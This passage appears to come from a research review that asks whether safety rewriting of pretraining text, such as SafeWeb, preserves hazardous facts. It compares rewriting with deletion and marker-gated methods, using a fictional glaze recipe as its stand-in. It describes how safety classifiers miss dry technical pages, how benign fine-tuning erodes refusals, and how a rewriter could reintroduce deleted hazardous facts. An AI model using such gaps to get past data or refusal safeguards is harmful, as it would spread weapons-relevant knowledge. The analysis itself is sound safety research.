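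The same could happen with a vague page about a hazardous procedure. If the page says only to fire Marrowby glaze "properly hot", a rewriter that knows the recipe might write "940 degrees". An audit that checked only the facts in the source would miss this, and might even report perfect fidelity. Let a be the number of correct hazardous facts that the rewriter adds for each one on the page. The condition for a rewrite to be worse than the untouched page, f × q > p, then becomes

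(f + a) × q > p

provided that the model learns the added facts as easily as the kept ones and couldn't have learned them from the rest of its training data. A rewriter that keeps 60% of the facts and adds one new fact for every five on the page then contributes as much as one that keeps 80% and adds none. A developer who has deleted dangerous pages could even bring some of their contents back by using a rewriter whose own training data included them.

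*Recycling the Web* (2025) introduced one of the rewriting methods compared in *RePro*. It reports that adding rewrites to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of general-knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. Facts the rewriter added could explain some of the gain, but so could clearer wording or the extra text.

Additions also complicate the audit. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) notes that plain-language summaries of medical research often include definitions, background and examples that the source lacks, and that automatic fact-checkers struggle with them. Counting every addition as an error would penalize correct explanations, but ignoring additions would let false ones through. The *PERCS* (2025) guidelines ask medical experts to mark incorrect definitions, synonyms and background information separately. For hazardous text, the auditor also has to record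 correct additions, which are the dangerous ones.

Some additions are false. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, the rewriter sometimes made up a fluent clinical story when the source page contained little information. It also turned cautious statements into confident claims, and in one case it reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) found that the most fluent systems were generally also very accurate, but that they could still produce long, convincing falsehoods, even when they had only one line to rewrite.

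Very small models have more trouble rewriting documents faithfully. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that in a test on 1,000 documents, a 1-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers 57% of the time when reformatting them. Rewarding the model for faithfulness during further training improved the results. Allen-Zhu and Li say a small model may be enough, but one this small seems to need extra training to do this well.

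How much an error reduces the hazard depends on which fact is wrong. A false explanation of why the glaze turns blue wouldn't stop anyone from making it, but firing at 490 degrees would ruin the bowl. A model can learn a wrong temperature from a clear rewrite as easily as a right one, so varied wording would make the wrong answer easier to extract. Such errors are unreliable protection, because a knowledgeable reader might spot the mistake or the model might learn the right figure from another page.

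### Several versions of the same page

If a developer rewrites a page several times, a fact that one version drops may survive in another. Suppose each version keeps a given fact with probability f, independently of the others. All M versions drop it with probability (1 − f)ᴹ, so the chance that at least one keeps it is

1 − (1 − f)ᴹ

The chance that at least two keep it also matters, because the biography experiments found a benefit from varied mentions. To get this, subtract the chance that exactly one version keeps the fact, which is M × f × (1 − f)ᴹ⁻¹. The average number of mentions is M × f. For three versions:

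| Chance that one version keeps the fact (f) | At least one version keeps it | At least two versions keep it | Average number of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 97.3% | 78.4% | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.6 |

Both values of f are illustrative. The higher is within the range for numbers in Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts, and the lower is close to the share of named details that GPT-5 failed to remove from the harder records. On these assumptions, a fact that a rewriter usually removes still has nearly an even chance of surviving in at least one of three versions.

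The assumption of independence may well be wrong. Suppose the rewriter's instructions lead it to keep the same 70% of facts every time and drop the other 30%, including all the quantities. The average is still 2.1 mentions per fact, but now 70% of the facts appear three times and the rest never appear. Even a hundred versions would include none of the quantities. Rewriting would therefore remove the dangerous part if it consists of quantities, but would repeat it in every version if it is among the facts the rewriter always keeps.

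Less extreme differences between facts also lower the result. If half the facts have a 90% chance of surviving in each version and the other half have a 50% chance, the average is still 70%. But three versions would then keep only

(99.9% + 87.5%) / 2 = 93.7%

of the facts at least once, compared with 97.3% when every fact has the same chance.

Versions can also overlap less than they would by chance. Han and colleagues' focus questions direct each rewrite towards a different part of the document. If three versions each kept a different third of the facts, together they would keep all of them, whereas three independent versions with f = 1/3 would keep only about 70%.

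If two versions of a document give a temperature of 940 degrees and one gives 490, a model trained on all three will probably favour 940. But if the rewriter makes the same mistake every time, extra versions will reinforce it.

Nakajima and Mizuno's collection has up to 23 rewrites of each abstract, so it could help test the assumption that rewrites lose facts independently. Anyone with the texts could count how often the same number from an abstract is missing from many models' rewrites. But a developer would more likely use one rewriter repeatedly, and one rewriter may drop the same facts more often than different models do. A more direct test would run the developer's own rewriter and prompts several times on the same pages and count how many versions kept each fact.

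## What a published safety-rewriting pipeline tells the rewriter to keep

SafeWeb contains more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, and Maini and colleagues published the scoring rubric and many of the prompts behind it. Their rewriter was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but weak rewriters produced training text about as useful as strong ones did in the experiments on auxiliary views. The prompts show what the researchers asked for, but not how many facts survived. They mainly asked the rewriter to keep a page's ideas and to write for children, which is hard to do when the page contains a dangerous recipe.

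### How pages reach the rewriter

Two models first score every page's safety from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). One is Qwen 2.5 7B, which follows a written rubric. The other is a much smaller classifier built on a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The pipeline uses the higher score because the researchers would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one.

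| Score | Examples from the rubric | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No inappropriate language or themes | Page enters the training data unchanged |
| 1 | Mild swearing, references to alcohol | Llama rewrites it for SafeWeb |
| 2 | Mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer | Llama rewrites it for SafeWeb |
| 3 | Stereotypes, brief mentions of weapons or crimes | Llama rewrites it for SafeWeb |
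| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activities | Page becomes a refusal and a moral lesson |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for harmful acts | Page becomes a refusal and a moral lesson |

For pages that score 4 or 5, a language model writes a dialogue in which a user makes a request drawn from the page and an assistant politely refuses. Llama then turns the dialogue into a short article about the ethical principle. Neither prompt includes an instruction to keep the page's facts. The user's request might still contain a detail or two ("How long do I hold Marrowby at 940?"), but most of a recipe would disappear, so this treatment comes close to deleting hazardous facts.

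If the scoring were perfect, an explicit guide to causing harm would get a 5 and never reach the SafeWeb prompts, so the worry about safety rewriting would apply mainly to pages that mention a dangerous process in passing. But on a held-out sample, the combined classifiers gave a score of 3 or higher to only 75% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher. They scored the rest between 0 and 2, so the pipeline would have rewritten those pages or left them alone. GPT-4o-mini had presumably given some of them a 3, which the pipeline is meant to rewrite anyway, but it may have given others a 4 or 5.

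### How the rubric treats dry technical text

Most of the rubric concerns offensive language, adult or violent themes, and advice. A dry laboratory protocol may contain none of these. If the glaze recipe were dangerous, "Marrowby glaze turns blue when the kiln holds at 940 degrees for six hours" would still fit the rubric's description of a score of 0 quite well, and the page would enter the training data unchanged. This is an interpretation of the rubric, and the paper gives no scores for such pages to confirm it.

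The embedding classifier's training data offers some support for this. The researchers started with 30,000 random web pages, most of them harmless. To make the classifier better at spotting harm, they added 3,000 4chan posts, 3,000 examples from a hate-speech dataset and 3,000 toxic comments. These examples can teach a classifier to recognize abuse, but they would probably do little to help it spot a dangerous procedure written in calm prose.

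Other parts of the rubric are evidence against this reading. It assigns a 5 to instructions for harmful acts whatever their tone, and lists "WMD" among its sample reasons for a score. A scoring model that identified a protocol's purpose could reasonably give it a 5.

The models also tended to rate harmless text as unsafe. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to a student's account of building motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure. The researchers used Qwen for the actual scoring, but the combined classifiers still flagged many pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0, so Llama probably rewrote some dry technical pages by mistake.

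The combined classifiers caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher. That figure doesn't show whether the rubric misses dangerous pages, because GPT-4o-mini followed the same rubric. If it gave a dangerous protocol a 0, a classifier that did the same would count as correct.

If a dry page scores 0, the pipeline doesn't rewrite it, so it doesn't become easier to learn from. But one of its facts may also appear in a rude forum post, which the pipeline might turn into a classroom lecture. The model would then train on both the dry page and the lecture.

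Even pages that deserve a 0 may contribute to harm. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that making each document safe isn't enough, because models may combine seemingly benign knowledge into unsafe behaviour. They use this argument to motivate a different method, which inserts short safety reflections into the training text.

### What the prompts say to keep and remove

Maini and colleagues mention 12 prompts and print seven. All seven tell the rewriter to write for middle-school pupils (roughly ages 11 to 14).

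| Format | What to do with the page's ideas | What to do with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | Retain all core ideas | Remove or rephrase it |
| Textbook chapter | Present all core ideas | Rephrase harsh ideas as neutral statements |
| Teacher's script | No specific instruction | Put clear warnings before it |
| TED-style talk | Retain all central ideas | Eliminate or reframe it |
| Parent and child talking | Discuss the ideas without omitting any | Have the parent rephrase and explain it |
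| Two friends talking | Retain the core ideas | Never express it in an encouraging way |
| Children's video | Present all essential ideas | Turn it into an educational explanation |

Six of the seven prompts include an instruction to keep the ideas. Only the podcast and talk prompts mention removing harmful content, and both allow the rewriter to reword it instead. None of the prompts mentions quantities. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, gave their paraphraser a list of details to preserve, including doses and laboratory values.

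The word "idea" is open to interpretation. A rewriter could follow the prompt and take the core idea of the glaze page to be that the blue needs a long, hot firing, or that it needs six hours at 940 degrees. Writing for twelve-year-olds favours the vaguer version, but if the page is little more than a recipe, a rewriter that drops the numbers has almost nothing left to present.

All seven prompts also require every sentence or line to be safe out of context. Taken strictly, this rule would exclude the dangerous part of a recipe, since "Hold Marrowby glaze at 940 degrees for six hours" is an instruction even on its own. But a small model that judges safety by tone might accept "Marrowby glaze needs six hours at 940 degrees, so only trained potters should fire it", which contains the same facts.

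The rule could even make a surviving fact easier to learn. A sentence that makes sense alone usually has to name its subject, where the original might have used "it". Repeating the full name this way helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models store facts with the name.

Sam and colleagues, who reused SafeWeb, say it is meant to preserve useful factual or domain knowledge while explaining when it is permissible to discuss a dangerous subject "at a high level". A high-level discussion of the glaze would leave out the temperature. The printed prompts don't limit the rewriter to high-level discussion, but one prompt that Maini and colleagues rejected did.

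### The rejected prompts

That early prompt told the rewriter to summarize a text's main points while "avoiding explicit details" and to introduce the result as a high-level overview. Maini and colleagues found the outputs too sanitized because they often skipped critical details. A later prompt asked for educational context and a disclaimer, but the rewrites were sometimes too wordy and still left out key points.

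The researchers got the best results by asking the rewriter for a script that a teacher could read aloud. In that prompt, they told it to retain "as much knowledge as possible" and not to eliminate any ideas. They also had GPT-4o suggest improvements to their prompts, and two of the four questions they list for it are about missing information. They therefore put much of their effort into reducing omissions, which means raising the fidelity f in the earlier notation.

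Rejecting the prompt that omitted details was right for history. A page that replaces a massacre with "some people were treated badly" teaches almost nothing, and leaving out the date protects nobody. For a hazardous recipe, though, omitting details is desirable. A model trained on "some glazes need intense heat and expert supervision" learns that the subject exists and is dangerous, but the sentence doesn't explain how to fire a bowl. The rejected prompt might therefore have been the better choice for technical procedures.

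A developer could use both kinds of prompt, rewriting historical pages as teacher's scripts and technical procedures as vaguer summaries, or could delete the procedures. But the 0-to-5 score doesn't separate harmful knowledge from harmful tone. Pages with social stereotypes and pages with brief mentions of weapons both score 3, so the developer would need another classifier to tell them apart.

The prompt that asked for maximum knowledge also warned that "ideas, quotes, and knowledge" could be harmful, and told the rewriter to filter out harmful content at its own discretion. The phrase "as much knowledge as possible" doesn't appear in any of the seven printed templates. A rewriter that followed all of these instructions carefully could justify removing a dangerous temperature, though Llama 3.1 8B may or may not have done so.

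### What happened to the postcard

Maini and colleagues print one example of a SafeWeb rewrite. The source is a web page about a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Llama turned it into a conversation between a parent and a child, of which the paper shows the opening. Auditing that part by the method described earlier gives this result:

| Fact on the original page | In the printed part of the rewrite | Result |
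|---|---|---|
| The picture is on a postcard | "a picture of a postcard" | Kept |
| It shows a lynching | The parent uses the word | Kept |
| It happened in Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" | Blurred |
| It happened in 1920 | "a long time ago" | Blurred |
| There were three victims | "some people" | Blurred |
| The victims were Black | "people who are different from us" | Blurred |
| Two bodies were hanging and one was on the ground | People were hanging | Blurred |
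| Such postcards were popular souvenirs | Not mentioned | Missing |

The rewrite kept two of eight facts, a fidelity of 25%. It also put the bodies in trees, which the original page doesn't mention, and added an explanation about racism and respect. In the abstract of the conference version, Maini and colleagues call their rewrites "safer narratives". This narrative omits most of the history that they wanted to preserve.

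This is the best published evidence that the pipeline might remove hazardous details. If the rewriter treated a recipe the same way, it would turn 940 degrees into "very hot" and six hours into "a long time". At a fidelity of 25%, the model would learn more extractable facts from the rewrite than from the original only if the rewrite made each surviving fact more than four times as easy to learn.

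This is only one example, and the conversation continues beyond the printed part, so the parent may mention Duluth later. A parent comforting a child also has good reason to be vague. Under the textbook template, the rewriter is supposed to include sections, definitions and examples, and to emphasize facts and the reasons behind them, so a chapter about the same postcard might well have included the date. Measuring fidelity for the whole dataset would require checking many pages in every format.

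### How SafeWeb compares with auxiliary views

The SafeWeb formats resemble the auxiliary views that helped models learn in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Both turn a document into another genre and explain it for learners. Both projects include textbook chapters, and SafeWeb's conversations, in which one speaker asks questions and the other explains, are similar to Lee and colleagues' question-and-answer pages.

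Lee and colleagues had their generator write for college students with some machine learning background, medical students and residents, and law students. Readers like these need technical terms and exact results, whereas a twelve-year-old listening to a podcast about a sensitive subject mostly needs to know why it is sensitive.

Lee and colleagues also had each set of views planned in advance, so different texts could cover different parts of the source. Maini and colleagues describe no planning step. A rewriter given a long page and one general instruction may keep the theme but lose the details, as the Kimi team found when models rewrote long documents all at once.

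SafeWeb rewrites should therefore teach explanations better than exact values. Even the views written for advanced students lacked most of the exact answer phrases from Lee and colleagues' factual test, and versions for children would probably lack more. A model might learn from SafeWeb why Marrowby glaze turns blue without learning the temperature. The explanation could still help it learn the temperature from another page, as background chapters did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

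### One rewrite or several

The benefit of auxiliary views came from about 27 texts per document. Maini and colleagues describe a program that chooses one prompt at random each time it rewrites a page, but they don't say how many times it rewrote each page. The training code might show this, but they list it as forthcoming on their project page.

If Llama rewrote each page once, a fact could appear in several formats only by being on several pages. With seven equally likely prompts, and k pages that state the same fact, the average number of different formats is

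7 × (1 − (6/7)ᵏ)

On average, a fact on one page would appear in 1 format, a fact on three pages in 2.6, and a fact on ten pages in 5.5. With 12 prompts, the averages would be 1, 2.8 and 7.0. Common facts would get most of the variety, although rare facts should gain more from it.

Rewriting each page several times would add variety, but perhaps not make coverage more complete. Lee and colleagues made 49 paraphrases of each of their documents and checked whether the answers to their factual questions appeared in them word for word. The source documents contained 70% of the answers, but all 49 paraphrases together contained only 60%, so at least one in seven of the answer phrases in the sources was missing from every paraphrase.

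The average paraphrase used the answer phrases a little more than half as often as its source did. If each version had dropped phrases independently at that rate, nearly every phrase would have survived in at least one of the 49. The paraphraser evidently tended to replace the same phrases every time. A paraphrase can drop a phrase and still keep the fact, but the result suggests that rewriting a document repeatedly won't necessarily recover a detail that the rewriter tends to change.

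Some models may have trained on the original pages as well. In one version of the method, Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random positions in pages they had scored as unsafe. Sam and colleagues call these pages annotated unsafe data, which suggests that the pages kept their original wording. If the training data included both a tagged page and its SafeWeb rewrite, the model could learn a fact from two wordings, or from the tagged page alone if the rewrite left it out. Neither group says whether the pages that Llama rewrote also appeared in tagged form.

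### Counting harmful phrases

Maini and colleagues checked their rewrites by counting harmful phrases. They listed about 50 phrases in each of 14 categories, such as "ballot stuffing" for elections and "bootleg album" for intellectual property, and used a search tool to count how often the phrases appeared per million tokens. The rate was much lower in the rewritten text than in the original web text. They didn't expect it to reach zero, because the rewrites still discuss the same subjects.

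This check can't detect a hazardous fact stated in neutral words. No list would include "940 degrees", so the glaze recipe would score zero before and after rewriting, whether or not the rewriter removed the temperature. The weapons list is mostly general names for weapons and materials, which a specialist describing one step of a process might never use.

The rate can also fall when nothing has gone. Suppose a 200-token page contains one listed phrase, and the rewriter keeps the phrase but adds 600 tokens of warnings and explanation. The rate falls from

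1 / 200 = 5,000 per million

to

1 / 800 = 1,250 per million

This is a 75% reduction, although the phrase is still there. The lists also count some harmless phrases as harmful content, such as "suicide hotline", so a rewriter that added a helpline to a page would make it look more harmful.

Maini and colleagues also report that pages with lower safety scores contain fewer of the listed phrases. As they say, this is what we would expect from a working classifier, but we would also see it if the scores mostly reflected vocabulary. In that case, both the scores and the phrase counts would miss the same dry technical pages.

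A fact-by-fact audit would be much more informative, and home-brewing recipes would be a harmless subject for one. The rubric gives pages that refer to alcohol a score of 1, so the pipeline should have rewritten many of these recipes. Like the glaze recipe, they contain ingredients, quantities, temperatures and steps in a fixed order, and an auditor could publish every result. Maini and colleagues released SafeWeb publicly, so anyone who could match the rewrites to their source pages could count how often each format kept the fermentation temperature. A rewriter would probably be more cautious with an alarming procedure than with a beer recipe, so the audit would tend to overestimate how many hazardous details survive.

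## What models trained on safety-rewritten text have been tested for

Finding out which facts a model learned from rewritten pages requires testing the model, because an audit of the pages shows only what it could have learned. Maini et al. and Sam et al. both pretrained models on SafeWeb and tested extensively whether those models comply with harmful requests, but neither group lists a test of hazardous knowledge. The closest substitute is a set of scores on ordinary trivia questions, and those scores are hard to interpret. Researchers who delete harmful text instead of rewriting it have tested their models' hazardous knowledge directly.

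### Attack success after training on mathematics

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of their web data, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At that point the models all refused most of the requests in four standard test sets, so the tests could hardly tell them apart. The researchers then fine-tuned them again on grade-school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to wear away a model's refusals. The attack success rates after the maths training were:

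| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewrites | 33.6% |
| Safe pages, rewrites and refusals | 25.1% |
| Safe pages, rewrites, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Deleting every page that scored above 0 made the model more compliant than training it on the raw data did. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewrites brought the compliance rate 10.2 points below that of the model trained only on safe pages and 5.2 points below that of the model trained on raw data.

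The refusals and moral lessons, which probably keep few of a page's facts, lowered the rate by another 13.6 points, nearly three-quarters of the total improvement over raw text. However, no model in this comparison trained on refusals and moral lessons without the rewrites, so the rewrites may have helped these additions work.

The paper's headline rate of about 8% also relies on the warning tags. During generation, a modified search discards the continuations most likely to lead to a tag. The rate therefore depends partly on this search, which someone who downloads the model can leave out.

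### Willingness and knowledge

An attack success rate measures how often a model complies, so even a useless answer counts as a success. A model that has learned that the glaze needs 940 degrees but refuses to give that figure counts as safe, though a different prompt or further training might elicit it.

The maths training nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model pretrained on raw text. Grade-school maths problems contain no hazardous facts, so the model had become more willing to answer without gaining any hazardous knowledge.

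Suppose a model complies with a share c of harmful requests, and its answers are correct with probability k when it complies. The share of requests that get a correct harmful answer is then

c × k

Adding the rewrites reduced c from 38.8%, the raw-data figure, to 33.6%. This reduction would be cancelled out if the rewrites raised k by a factor of

38.8 / 33.6 ≈ 1.15

for example from 20% to 23%. With the refusals and moral lessons included, k would have to nearly double. Someone who can retrain the model can push c towards 1, and then only k matters. Maini and colleagues didn't measure k. For many of the requests in such tests it would mean little anyway, because writing an abusive message takes no rare facts.

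O'Brien and colleagues applied their grader, which also checks correctness, to two of Maini and colleagues' models, the raw-data baseline and one trained on filtered data. The study therefore gives no such score for a model trained on rewrites. The filtered model was slightly more resistant to retraining than the baseline, but much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that deleting generally harmful text doesn't reliably make a model less compliant.

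### Trivia scores and the timing of rewrites

Sam and colleagues studied when in pretraining a developer should introduce SafeWeb and the other interventions. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe pages only and adding the interventions at different points. They then tested the models on seven standard benchmarks. In one of them, TriviaQA, the model answers trivia questions without a list of options, which tests something close to extraction in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense.

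| When the interventions began | Share of training that included them | TriviaQA | Average of the other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| After 20% of training | 80% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| After 60% of training | 40% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never (safe pages only) | 0% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

The model that had the interventions from the start answered about twice as many trivia questions correctly as the safe-only model, although the two scored about the same on the other benchmarks. The rewrites may have supplied facts that deletion had removed, since wars, crimes and disasters are common trivia subjects and pages about them often score above 0. If so, SafeWeb keeps some facts from its source pages, and it might keep hazardous ones too.

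But the scores don't rise steadily with exposure. A steady rise would have put the model that had the interventions for 40% of training at about 8.7%, but it scored 5.8%, slightly below the model that never had them. Perhaps the interventions take a long time to help, or one of the runs was unusual.

Sam and colleagues don't report repeating any of the pretraining runs, each of which took 32 high-end processors about a week, and the benchmark scores have no error bars. The choice of questions can't explain the largest gap, between 12.7% and 6.0%, because the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points even with only 1,000 questions. Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out because they would affect every question.

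Besides the rewrites, the training data included refusals, moral lessons, and possibly raw pages with warning tags. Sam and colleagues ran their experiments both with and without the tags, but don't say which version produced the benchmark scores. If it was the tagged version, the model also trained on harmful pages in their original wording and could have learned the trivia from them.

The format of the new text might also matter. The refusals and some of the SafeWeb rewrites are dialogues, so models trained on them had more exposure to questions and answers. In the biography experiments, mixing questions into pretraining made other facts easier to extract. The same effect could raise a trivia score even if the rewrites added no relevant facts. The TriviaQA prompts also contained no worked examples, which would favour a model that could already give short answers.

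The scores are also limited as evidence about paraphrasing because the table compares the interventions with deletion and includes no model trained on the raw pages. They can help show whether f × q exceeds zero, but not whether it exceeds p. Maini and colleagues did compare their models with one trained on raw text, using benchmarks that included TriviaQA, and described the results as comparable. If rewriting made facts much easier to learn, one might expect a large gain in recall, and these results show no sign of one. But the auxiliary-view experiments found little benefit at 1 billion parameters and more at 7 billion, so tests at 1.7 billion may understate the effect.

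The timing study gives more evidence that willingness and knowledge can change separately. Under ordinary text generation, before fine-tuning, the models whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the safe-only model was the least safe. The 60% model was therefore less compliant than the safe-only model, even though their trivia scores were nearly the same.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge after deletion

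O'Brien and colleagues designed their study to measure how filtering affects a model's knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens, with and without documents about hazardous biology, until the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the WMDP biology questions. That score was high enough for filtering to produce a measurable drop. The scores below are for the two subsets of WMDP that are harder to answer by guessing.

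| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, each answer rated separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the model rated each answer separately, the strong filter lowered its score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The multiple-choice scores stayed higher, perhaps because the models could still use clues in the options.

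The strong filter deleted every document with two or more terms from a technical vocabulary list, about 8% of the total. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it kept documents that a classifier judged harmless. Neither filter changed general ability much.

Anthropic tried something similar with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that deletion lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction, because it removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing:

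(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the lead on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, science, code or prose, though the maths results were noisy. Their model was not far above chance to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how deletion would affect a more knowledgeable model.

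They also found that good results on documents don't guarantee good results on models. The classifier that did best on their synthetic test documents was a poor addition to the filter. When they deleted only documents that both this classifier and one that needs less compute had flagged, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly. The count of harmful phrases in SafeWeb is also a result on documents, so it may not predict how a model trained on SafeWeb will behave.

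The effects of deletion also seem to last. When O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) continued training their filtered models on harmless encyclopedia text, the hazardous-knowledge scores didn't recover. The filtered models also withstood far more retraining on related scientific text than models with safeguards added after pretraining, although the researchers don't claim unlimited protection. Refusals are much less durable, as Maini and colleagues found when they trained models on maths. Chen and colleagues left retraining to future work.

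Sam and colleagues treat the filtering behind their safe-only model as equivalent to O'Brien and colleagues' deletion, but the two methods remove different documents. A dry technical page that scores 0 stays in the safe-only data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms would flag its vocabulary. The rise in attack success from 38.8% to 43.8% is therefore poor evidence against deleting technical documents.

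### Rewritten documents in a deletion study

O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing safety-rewritten text. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite biology papers so that the advanced details were false, then mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the last stage of training. These papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores, although the researchers had expected the false details to suppress hazardous knowledge further.

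The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. Some true background knowledge may also have survived the rewriting, because one version of the instructions told Claude to leave commonly known biology alone. A safety-rewritten corpus could therefore raise a model's WMDP score without teaching it any hazardous facts. To check whether a higher score reflects hazardous knowledge, evaluators would need to ask the model open-ended questions about details that the auditors had traced through the rewrites.

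In another part of the study, O'Brien and colleagues assumed that changing a text's genre leaves its hazardous knowledge in place. To train their classifier, they had Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind SafeWeb, turn papers into lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They labeled the new versions of hazardous papers as hazardous too, so that the classifier would recognize the knowledge in other genres. They didn't instruct Llama to make the text safer, but the classifier is still meant to remove hazardous lectures of the kind that SafeWeb's prompts might produce.

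### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Some developers deliberately keep hazardous knowledge in their models. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) continue a model's pretraining on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker precedes the answer and to refuse when it doesn't. The company running the model controls the marker and never gives it to the public.

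For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The average over three parts of a general-knowledge test fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Without the answer options, the original model got 42.7% of the hazardous questions right, while the new one got 5.3% right and refused 87.9%.

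A low score means something quite different here than after deletion, because the model still has the knowledge. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that label harmful text and train on it anyway, and it also applies to Maini and colleagues' warning tags. Lee, Han and Yun accept the limitation and claim protection only against people who use the model through a company's service, not against anyone who has the model itself.

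### The defence of safety rewriting

SafeWeb and its accompanying datasets are meant to change how a model behaves across many kinds of harm, including harassment, fraud and adult content, so much of this criticism arguably misses the purpose of safety rewriting. Attack success is a reasonable measure of that behavior, and models improved on it. Sam and colleagues say the approach probably needs further work for particular capabilities such as bioweapons and cybersecurity.

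Most harmful text contains no hazardous facts. Deleting all of it would remove a lot of history, news and ordinary argument but barely change what a model knows about weapons. In the timing study, the safe-only model was the most compliant before fine-tuning and scored less than half as high on trivia as the model with interventions from the start. These results favour rewriting a racist forum thread over deleting it.

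There is also some evidence that a model refuses better when it has learned about the danger. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish safe from harmful text using the models' internal representations. The classifiers did best on models that had received the interventions early, particularly when the interventions included the tags.

Lee, Han and Yun tested the idea more directly by varying what share of the hazardous answers in their fine-tuning data were correct, from 30% to 100%. The models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs) but unlikely to be due to chance.

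But the case is much weaker for weapons-relevant facts. A model can learn to refuse to give the recipe without learning the glaze's firing temperature. Lee, Han and Yun's result suggests that learning the temperature might still make the refusals more precise, but a model scores well on their measure of precision mainly by not refusing harmless questions.

In an open-answer test, the model trained on hazardous answers refused 30.1% of questions about ordinary virology, compared with 48.2% for a model trained only to refuse. It also correctly answered 5.3% of the hazardous questions, compared with 2.0% for the other model. The extra knowledge made the model more useful and slightly less safe. That may be a good trade for routine medical questions, but it is a bad one for facts that could help someone kill many people.

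A developer could also delete technical documents about weapons and rewrite other harmful pages. None of these studies tested that combination, but O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the deletions would reduce general ability only slightly.

Deletion would still inconvenience some legitimate scientists, since the same facts can help with vaccines. For models that a company runs on its own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could let the model look up the deleted documents only for trusted researchers.
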